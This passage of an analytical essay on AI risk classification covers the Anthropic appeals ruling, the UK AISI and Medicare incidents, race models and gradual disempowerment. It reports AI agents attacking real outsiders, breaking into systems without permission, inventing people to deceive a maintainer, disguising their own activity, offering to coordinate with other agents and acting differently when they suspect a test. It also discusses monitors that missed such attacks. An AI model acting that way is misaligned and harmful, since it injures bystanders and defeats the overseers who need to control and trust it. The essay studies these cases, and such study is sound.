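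The appeals judges also disagreed about whether intention matters. The law they applied defines a supply chain risk with verbs including "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "manipulate", and Anthropic argued that it covered only people who mean harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports the majority's reply that Anthropic's conduct mattered, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, but it quotes both opinions directly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

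Henderson's reading and the 2008 book's headings both depend on intention. The majority ignored why people act. If Bostrom and Ćirković had done the same, they could have put climate change and nuclear war under the same heading.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. Lin's ruling had blocked the wider measures, Trump's ban across the government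 and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

### Lawful orders and the 2008 headings

Anthropic's lawsuits were about how the government treated the company, so neither court had to decide whether a government should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Suppose a government uses AI for both, its orders are lawful, and the AI carries them out exactly.

Autonomous weapons are fairly easy to classify. The editors put nuclear war under hostile acts, even though a president who orders a nuclear strike may be acting within the law. A war fought with autonomous weapons would belong there too. If the AI attacked people nobody meant to attack, which is the case Anthropic emphasised, that would be an accident.

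Surveillance is harder to classify under the book's headings. Officials who use AI to watch a whole population may sincerely want to catch terrorists, and judges may approve. The system has not malfunctioned, and the officials do not see themselves as harming anyone. If a later government uses the same system to find and imprison its opponents, the imprisonment is a hostile act, but it is an unintended consequence for the officials who built the system. The headings do not show whose intentions count when one group builds a system and another uses it.

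Caplan's chapter has the same difficulty without AI. He expects any world government would begin democratically, and he fears people might create one in response to exaggerated dangers, "paving the way for an unanticipated global catastrophe" (p. 514). Like the programmers in Yudkowsky's chapter, the founders of such a government would mean well. The editors could still put totalitarianism under hostile acts because a regime that rules by terror does so on purpose, whatever its founders wanted.

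A rule that allows "all lawful uses" excludes an ordinary coup, which is illegal, but it offers less protection against a leader who gets the law changed first, or against a new kind of surveillance that no law yet covers. A company's own restrictions are also a weak safeguard, since a government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns. A statute could bind the government whichever supplier it used, but only while the legislature and the courts could enforce it.

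Better control over AI could make this danger worse. Yudkowsky hoped for a reliable method of setting an AI's goals. A ruler who had such a method could build an army that never refuses an order, and would no longer have to worry about subordinates' doubts, which Caplan thought had done much to end totalitarian rule.

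## Harmful acts by AI agents that no person intended

The spies who used Claude in 2025 chose their own victims. In July 2026, a later Claude model targeted people nobody had asked it to target, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced AI models can do. That summer, an OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website. Police would want to question a person who did either of these things, but nobody had wanted the AI systems to do them.

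### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

To measure how well AI models can hack, UK AISI gave agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so that they could see the models at their most capable. They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

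Most runs went as planned, but in ten an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs and for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

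The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it judged that several attempts had only narrowly failed, and that alert people had stopped them where no technical barrier would have. AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when data started leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

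Mistakes in the set-up explain some of this. In some runs, the agent concluded from a badly configured prompt that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, it had the instructions it needed and still targeted outsiders.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it took them for characters, the attack resulted from a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it.

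AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the software periodically condenses the record into a summary, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went in and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

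After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but it kept attacking. With all sixteen additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Less capable Claude models used them less often. A model that was merely confused should have made mistakes in both directions, so the researchers suspected "motivated reasoning", meaning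 reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's findings in October, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The researchers also wrote 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

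| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
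| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than GPT-6 Astra's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. GPT-6 Astra's zero is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

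### The Medicare portal

Much less is public about the Australian case. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service was a website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the fullest account of what ministers said. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, assumed there were commercial reasons for having the agent find out how much was being spent on particular medicines. When the site denied the agent information, the agent got into the systems behind the public pages without permission. ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, but Hopewell (2026), in *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals*, puts it in June.

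The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data it did access "not particularly sensitive". Officials closed the site and moved the data to safer systems. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

Albanese also objected to how OpenAI had reported the breach. OpenAI emailed a department's general address on 10 September, and the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days later. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Marles agreed that OpenAI had not intended the actions but did not consider that much of an excuse. He compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence and said, "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here."

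Albanese announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had missed the breach. A charge might be difficult to prove, because hacking laws generally require that a person meant to gain access and knew it was not allowed. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge, and a court cannot try the agent.

In August AISI saw no clear sign outside testing of behaviour like that in the British case. Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case also weakens that reassurance because, if Albanese was right about the task, the OpenAI agent was only looking up statistics.

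### Whose intention counts

Both incidents were unintended consequences if we classify them by what people wanted. AISI's staff wanted a measurement, and whoever set the Australian task apparently wanted some figures. In Yudkowsky's terms, both were technical failures. But what the agents did looks like hostile action. For example, inventing people to win a stranger's trust would be fraud if a person did it.

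Harm can be skilful without being hostile. A virus can evade the immune system by elaborate means, and nobody calls it hostile. But a virus evolves this ability over many generations, while Mythos 5 adapted to one maintainer's objections within a single task, in words it chose for that purpose. A closer comparison would be an employee who broke into a ministry's computers to finish a report. We would say the employee did it on purpose, even if the employer was horrified.

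The comparison works only if an AI can have purposes in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", meaning that it would have no feelings about us, and the incidents support him. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that Mythos 5 was hostile to the maintainer, whose approval it needed. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, it found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they had been given.

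A hostile act doesn't require hatred. A burglar may feel nothing about the family he robs, and the crew of a missile submarine need not hate the city they destroy. Yudkowsky's remark rules out malice in a machine but leaves open whether the machine can do harm on purpose.

### What it would take to ascribe an intention to an AI

By a low standard, a system has intentions if treating it as though it had aims helps us predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires amounts to little more than being predictable in this way. Both agents easily meet this standard. Someone who knew only that Mythos 5 was trying to get the flag could have predicted that it would try another route whenever one was blocked. They could have made the same prediction by treating it as what Yudkowsky calls an "optimization process", without referring to a mind. But by this standard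 a chess program also intends to take its opponent's queen, and few people would blame it for that.

We usually hold someone responsible only if they know roughly what they are doing and that knowledge affects what they do. A soldier who fires live ammunition in what he believes is an exercise means to pull the trigger but not to kill anyone. We would believe that he didn't mean to kill if he stopped as soon as he learned the truth.

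Mythos 5 failed that test in the replays. If it had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, sixteen pieces of evidence to the contrary should have made a difference. Either it did not hold that belief or the belief did not affect what it did, and both possibilities greatly weaken the innocent explanation.

In July, Anthropic gave a similar explanation for other incidents, reporting that Claude models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and regretted relying on what Claude had said it believed. In the worst of those incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely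 to recognise that the system was real. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Training may have given Mythos 5 one set of habits for answering questions and another for long, difficult tasks, with no single belief behind both. We therefore cannot conclude that it knew what it was doing and did it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, though they say that their evidence is indirect. A man who says that theft is wrong and then steals has still stolen on purpose, but we have other grounds for thinking that he has beliefs. It is unclear whether the model has any. When Anthropic tried to read the model's internal activity, it found only weak hints that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

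In the replays, evidence that the model would hurt someone had no visible effect on its behaviour, while an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 runs out of 25. An agent set on doing harm would presumably have ignored both, so this pattern looks more like indifference than intent to harm. Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for its models' willingness to keep trying even when this could lead to harm.

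Recklessness falls between the book's two headings, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Climate change is one precedent, since people knowingly go on causing it, but burning coal isn't an attack on anyone. Nuclear war is a better precedent because the editors classified it by the attack rather than by its side effects. Mythos 5's plan depended on deceiving the maintainer, so if it intended anything, it intended that deception. The British incident was therefore an attempted hostile act if an AI's intentions count at all, and an accident if they don't.

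In 2008 the editors could ignore the possibility that an AI might itself intend harm, since no AI then came close to meeting even a modest standard for having intentions. Under their rule, only what people want matters, so harm that an AI agent causes and no person wanted is still an unintended consequence. The rule also has the practical advantage of directing attention to people, who can be fined, sued or persuaded, whereas the prospect of prison cannot deter an AI agent.

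### One attack, two sets of precautions

If AISI treated the attack on the open-source project as an accident, its staff would fix what went wrong by checking that agents can solve each challenge within the rules, stating those rules in the prompt and restricting internet access to what the task needs. Anthropic would look for the fault in its training. AISI has begun checking its tasks and tightening its network controls. Anthropic found that more alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its makers intend, reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

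Suppose instead that AISI treats the same attack as the work of an intruder. Its staff would assume that the next agent will look for a way round their fixes. They would limit what it can reach however well it has behaved, keep agents from leaving messages for one another, and distrust its explanations. Distrusting explanations matters because the monitors Anthropic tested that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the attack on the Python library. The monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

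Many of these precautions make sense whether or not a person intended the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and faults in the models. The open-source maintainer did not need to know whether a criminal or a malfunctioning agent was responsible, since refusing suspicious code works against both.

The two approaches differ more over how much a partial success is worth. An instruction that stops 22 attacks out of 25 is a great improvement if the remaining three are random faults that do little damage. It is a poor defence against an intruder who can keep trying. If each run had a 12% chance of ending in an attack, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be

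1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72.

Engineers can trust a test of a repaired brake because the brake behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. A clean test result is weaker evidence about an AI agent, which may behave differently if it suspects a test. Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Investigators have to allow for this uncertainty whether or not the agents have intentions.

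### How large METR judged the risk to be

Neither incident came close to a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had considered whether the company's models could cause one. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the faults it knew of would probably do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also expected its safeguards to limit the damage if something went wrong. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

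METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July. Unlike Anthropic, they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were too limited for a catastrophe, and they put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

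The review was brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed. Reviewers are usually more polite when the company under review has a veto, so the criticisms are probably more informative than the agreement.

METR has better evidence than the careless builder in Yudkowsky's chapter, but its judgement also depends on the AI being weak, and that weakness does not last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research and development. Limited ability also helps to explain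 why the British incident was not worse. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in AISI's simulations, it was usually because of a practical obstacle, such as failing to get an email account. A more capable model would get past more of these obstacles.

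## Competition between developers and the gradual loss of human influence

AI companies keep building more capable models partly because their rivals do. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI progress might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress for everyone at once.

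A catastrophe caused by competition between developers and the gradual loss of human influence might involve no attacker or malfunction. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and competition and would remain even if any single actor behaved differently.

### Beyond accidents and misuse

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI policy divided AI's risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system going wrong. Policymakers who think this way will write ethical guidelines for engineers and punish culprits, and may overlook earlier causes that they could do more about.

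The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested imagining that one person had behaved differently. Removing a terrorist's motive or making an engineer more careful can prevent a particular harm, but in many situations the risk would stay about the same whoever changed their behaviour. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

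Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies planned to mobilise by rail, on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among governments that were mostly acting defensively into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

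Historians disagree about how much the railways contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The example also shows that structural causes can lead to hostile acts. Governments deliberately sent their armies to fight, so the war would count as a hostile act under the 2008 book's headings even if railway timetables did much to cause it.

AI could change incentives as the railways did. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track a rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis. AI would make nuclear war more likely in this case, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are unsure how plausible this is. They also mention more ordinary effects, such as monopolies, lost jobs and less privacy.

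Incentives also affect how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

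The Uber crash does not quite meet the definition of a structural risk, because the car would probably have stopped if those engineers had left the brake on. The risk of a similar crash might have stayed the same, however, since other engineers under the same pressure could have taken a different shortcut. A government can reduce such pressure within its borders through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

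### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Bostrom had co-edited the 2008 book, and the paper cites Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be so powerful that only the winner matters.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

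c − s.

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, both know this, and the enmity is 1. If both take every precaution, A scores −0.3 and B scores −0.5, so A wins and its AI is safe. B gets nothing, so it has a reason to lower its safety to 0.79. That raises its score to −0.29, just enough to win, with a 79% chance of success and a 21% chance of causing a disaster. A would then get nothing, so it lowers its safety to 0.98 and retakes the lead. B then drops to 0.77, and so on.

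The cuts stop when A's safety falls to 0.2. A's score is then 0.5, which B cannot beat even by giving up every precaution. A wins the race and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, although each cut was a rational response to the previous one.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call A's lead in capability Δ. If A's safety is s, B can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to B. Letting A win is worth s(1 − e). B has no reason to overtake once these are equal:

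s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If Δ/e is 1 or more, A can take every precaution and still win. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| A's lead in capability | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, A's prospects would be worth 1 instead of 0.4 if neither team had cut its precautions, and B's would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to stay careful, provided each could trust the other to keep it. With an enmity of 1, B would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it gets nothing whether A succeeds or causes a disaster.

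In the model, if the enmity is 1 and A refuses to race, taking every precaution whatever B does, B needs to lower its safety only to just under 0.8 to win. A loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%.

If a team C with a capability of 0.4 joins and A refuses to race, B and C race each other. B's lead over C is only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%, and A's caution has made things worse. Some people at AI companies justify staying in the race with a similar argument, that a careful developer who dropped out would leave the field to others. In the model, this argument holds when the remaining competitors are close in capability, but not when only one is left.

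Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows even its own capability. If both know both capabilities, it averages 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80%.

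These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that the winner takes everything, which is close to Yudkowsky's first-mover effect. If progress is gradual and several companies can share the market, a company loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although customers may well avoid an unreliable AI.

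### A safety promise that depends on rivals

At least one developer accounts for its rivals' behaviour in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards the company will require for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

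Under the heading "Marginal risk", the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system this dangerous without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

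Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. There is a reasonable case for it, since OpenAI's restrictions protect fewer people if a careless competitor offers anyone the same dangerous help. But if every careful company adopted the clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for the whole industry, and the others would only have to stay somewhat above it. Each company could also argue correctly that its own change added little risk, although the changes together added a lot. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

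The framework was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement linked to the framework's April 2025 version. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company would revise the framework. It also reported that OpenAI had temporarily slowed training, pausing it for two weeks for some of its latest models.

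OpenAI therefore became more cautious that summer without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is some evidence against a simple reading of the race model, in which a close rival keeps a team from slowing down. But the pause was short, and OpenAI has since argued that shared rules are needed so that careful companies do not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 30 November proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company did not comply.

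Measuring progress towards a shared limit is also difficult. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes the average token easier to predict. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any limit than they were.

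Scoring whole passages instead of tokens would probably remove this difference. However, every company would also learn from comparable scores how close its rivals were, and that kind of information made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. Publishing the scores would be safest if the companies had already agreed on a limit and could check that everyone respected it.

### Gradual disempowerment

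People might also lose control of their future without a race to build one decisive machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if AI improves steadily and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument begins with the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever existed without it. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.

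When someone buys a cup of coffee, farmers, drivers and baristas supply it to earn money, and the customer can pay because other people value his own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

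Humans could lose influence without any company intending it. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AI make faster and better decisions. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

Governments would face similar pressure. Rulers extended political rights and built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. States that depend on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and the same might become true of a state that depended on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and officials would lose the power to refuse an order, as they would in an AI-enabled coup, but without anyone having planned it.

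The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that wrote and passed on most of what people read could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, which became training data for later models. Users could then easily get other companies' models to behave similarly.

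These changes could reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising to protect its position. Attempts to help can also move the problem from the economy to politics. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

At first, people might be richer than ever but have little say over anything important, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Later, they might be unable to afford land or energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them. In the worst case, they would live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they could neither understand nor influence. Every AI might still be doing what its user asked, so making each one obedient would not prevent this outcome.

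### How convincing the argument is

Earlier technologies destroyed jobs but still left most people better off. The paper argues that AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both, which would leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, though it does not show that the pattern will break.

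A harder objection to the argument is that if people own AI systems that obey them, they still direct the economy even when nobody works. Pensioners already live on savings and taxes, and governments do not ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income from shares or from the state, but doubt that it would bring them much influence. Other people's votes and work help protect pensioners today, and nobody knows whether property rights and elections would survive if the whole population were in the same position.

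Norway is some evidence that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' money. It was a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one even though oil made its government rich. But Norway still needs its people to work, run the administration and serve in the army, so it is only a partial test.

People might also notice what was happening and stop it while they still could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption as humans lose influence. Such progress is not guaranteed. Millions of people who lost their jobs could vote for restrictions, and companies would lose many of their customers. The process would continue only if AI made people dispensable before their anger changed government policy.

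Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who benefit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that a country that held back alone would fall behind the others. These pressures would make a successful response harder but not impossible. The argument is strongest on why companies and governments would want to replace people, because each can gain by doing so even if everyone loses in the end. It is weaker on why the loss of human influence would be permanent. Societies have reversed unpopular economic changes before, and the claim that they could not reverse this one depends on how completely AI takes over policing, armies and public debate.

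### Climate change and the AI chapter

The 2008 book had no term for structural risk, but climate change is a clear example. If a single power station closed, or one small country stopped burning fuel, the planet would warm almost as much. The book classed both climate change and AI as unintended consequences, so that category already included a structural risk.

Gradual disempowerment would fit there too, but it is less clear whether its milder form would meet the editors' definition of an existential risk, which required extinction or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. People who had lost all influence might still be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues consider even that outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources for purposes it chose.

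A race between developers is less like climate change, because in the race model the winner causes the whole disaster, whereas climate change comes from the combined emissions of many sources that each do little harm. One developer's shortcut also gives the others a reason to take shortcuts, while one country's emissions don't force its neighbours to emit more. In both cases, though, each actor gains from behaviour whose harm falls mostly on others.

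In his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote about a race that a Friendly AI has to win. He also dismissed plans that would need every developer to cooperate as unworkable, because a single defector could ruin them. He hoped to avoid this structural problem by finding a technical solution that one group could carry out alone.

Yudkowsky paid much less attention to why developers might cut corners. The builders in his examples fail mainly because they misunderstand what they are building. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams know the exact probability of disaster and take the risk anyway. Better understanding would prevent the failures in Yudkowsky's examples, but it would not stop these teams from taking the risk. That would require less enmity between them, a bigger lead for the team in front or an enforceable agreement.

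The chapter comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment in one sentence on page 330. Yudkowsky imagines many AIs as a tribe living alongside the human tribe. The AI tribe might come to dominate the world economically and control the future, while pursuing goals that seem worthless to us. He classes this outcome with the shrieks, whimpers and crunches of Bostrom's 2002 paper, but does not explain how it would happen. His AIs have goals of their own, while those in the 2025 paper may just be doing what their owners ask.

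### The dispute over the word "accident"

David Krueger, an AI researcher who later contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He pointed out that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom include race dynamics and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

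Krueger argues that calling such a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger also considers "misuse" the wrong word, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that the main problem was treating the two words as the only options.

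Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people are often blamed for accidents. If someone accepts a dare to drive with his eyes shut and hits a shop, the crash is an accident and also his fault. The official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep some word for the distinction between accidental and deliberate harm, because newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI must be about people using it to kill on purpose, even when he repeatedly tells them otherwise.

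Byrnes agreed, however, that accidents and misuse do not cover every case. In his example, two countries each use advanced AI to try to win a war, and between them they wipe out humanity. Both AIs do roughly what their generals want, and neither country intends the result. The 2008 editors would probably have called this a hostile act, as they did a nuclear war whose effects spread far beyond the countries fighting it.

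Rob Bensinger, another participant, thought that the distinction was sound and depended on whether the developers intended the harm. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would count that as an accident, because a person's plans for an AI do not matter if he cannot direct it. This closely resembles the argument from control that may explain the book's placement of AI. Bensinger also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

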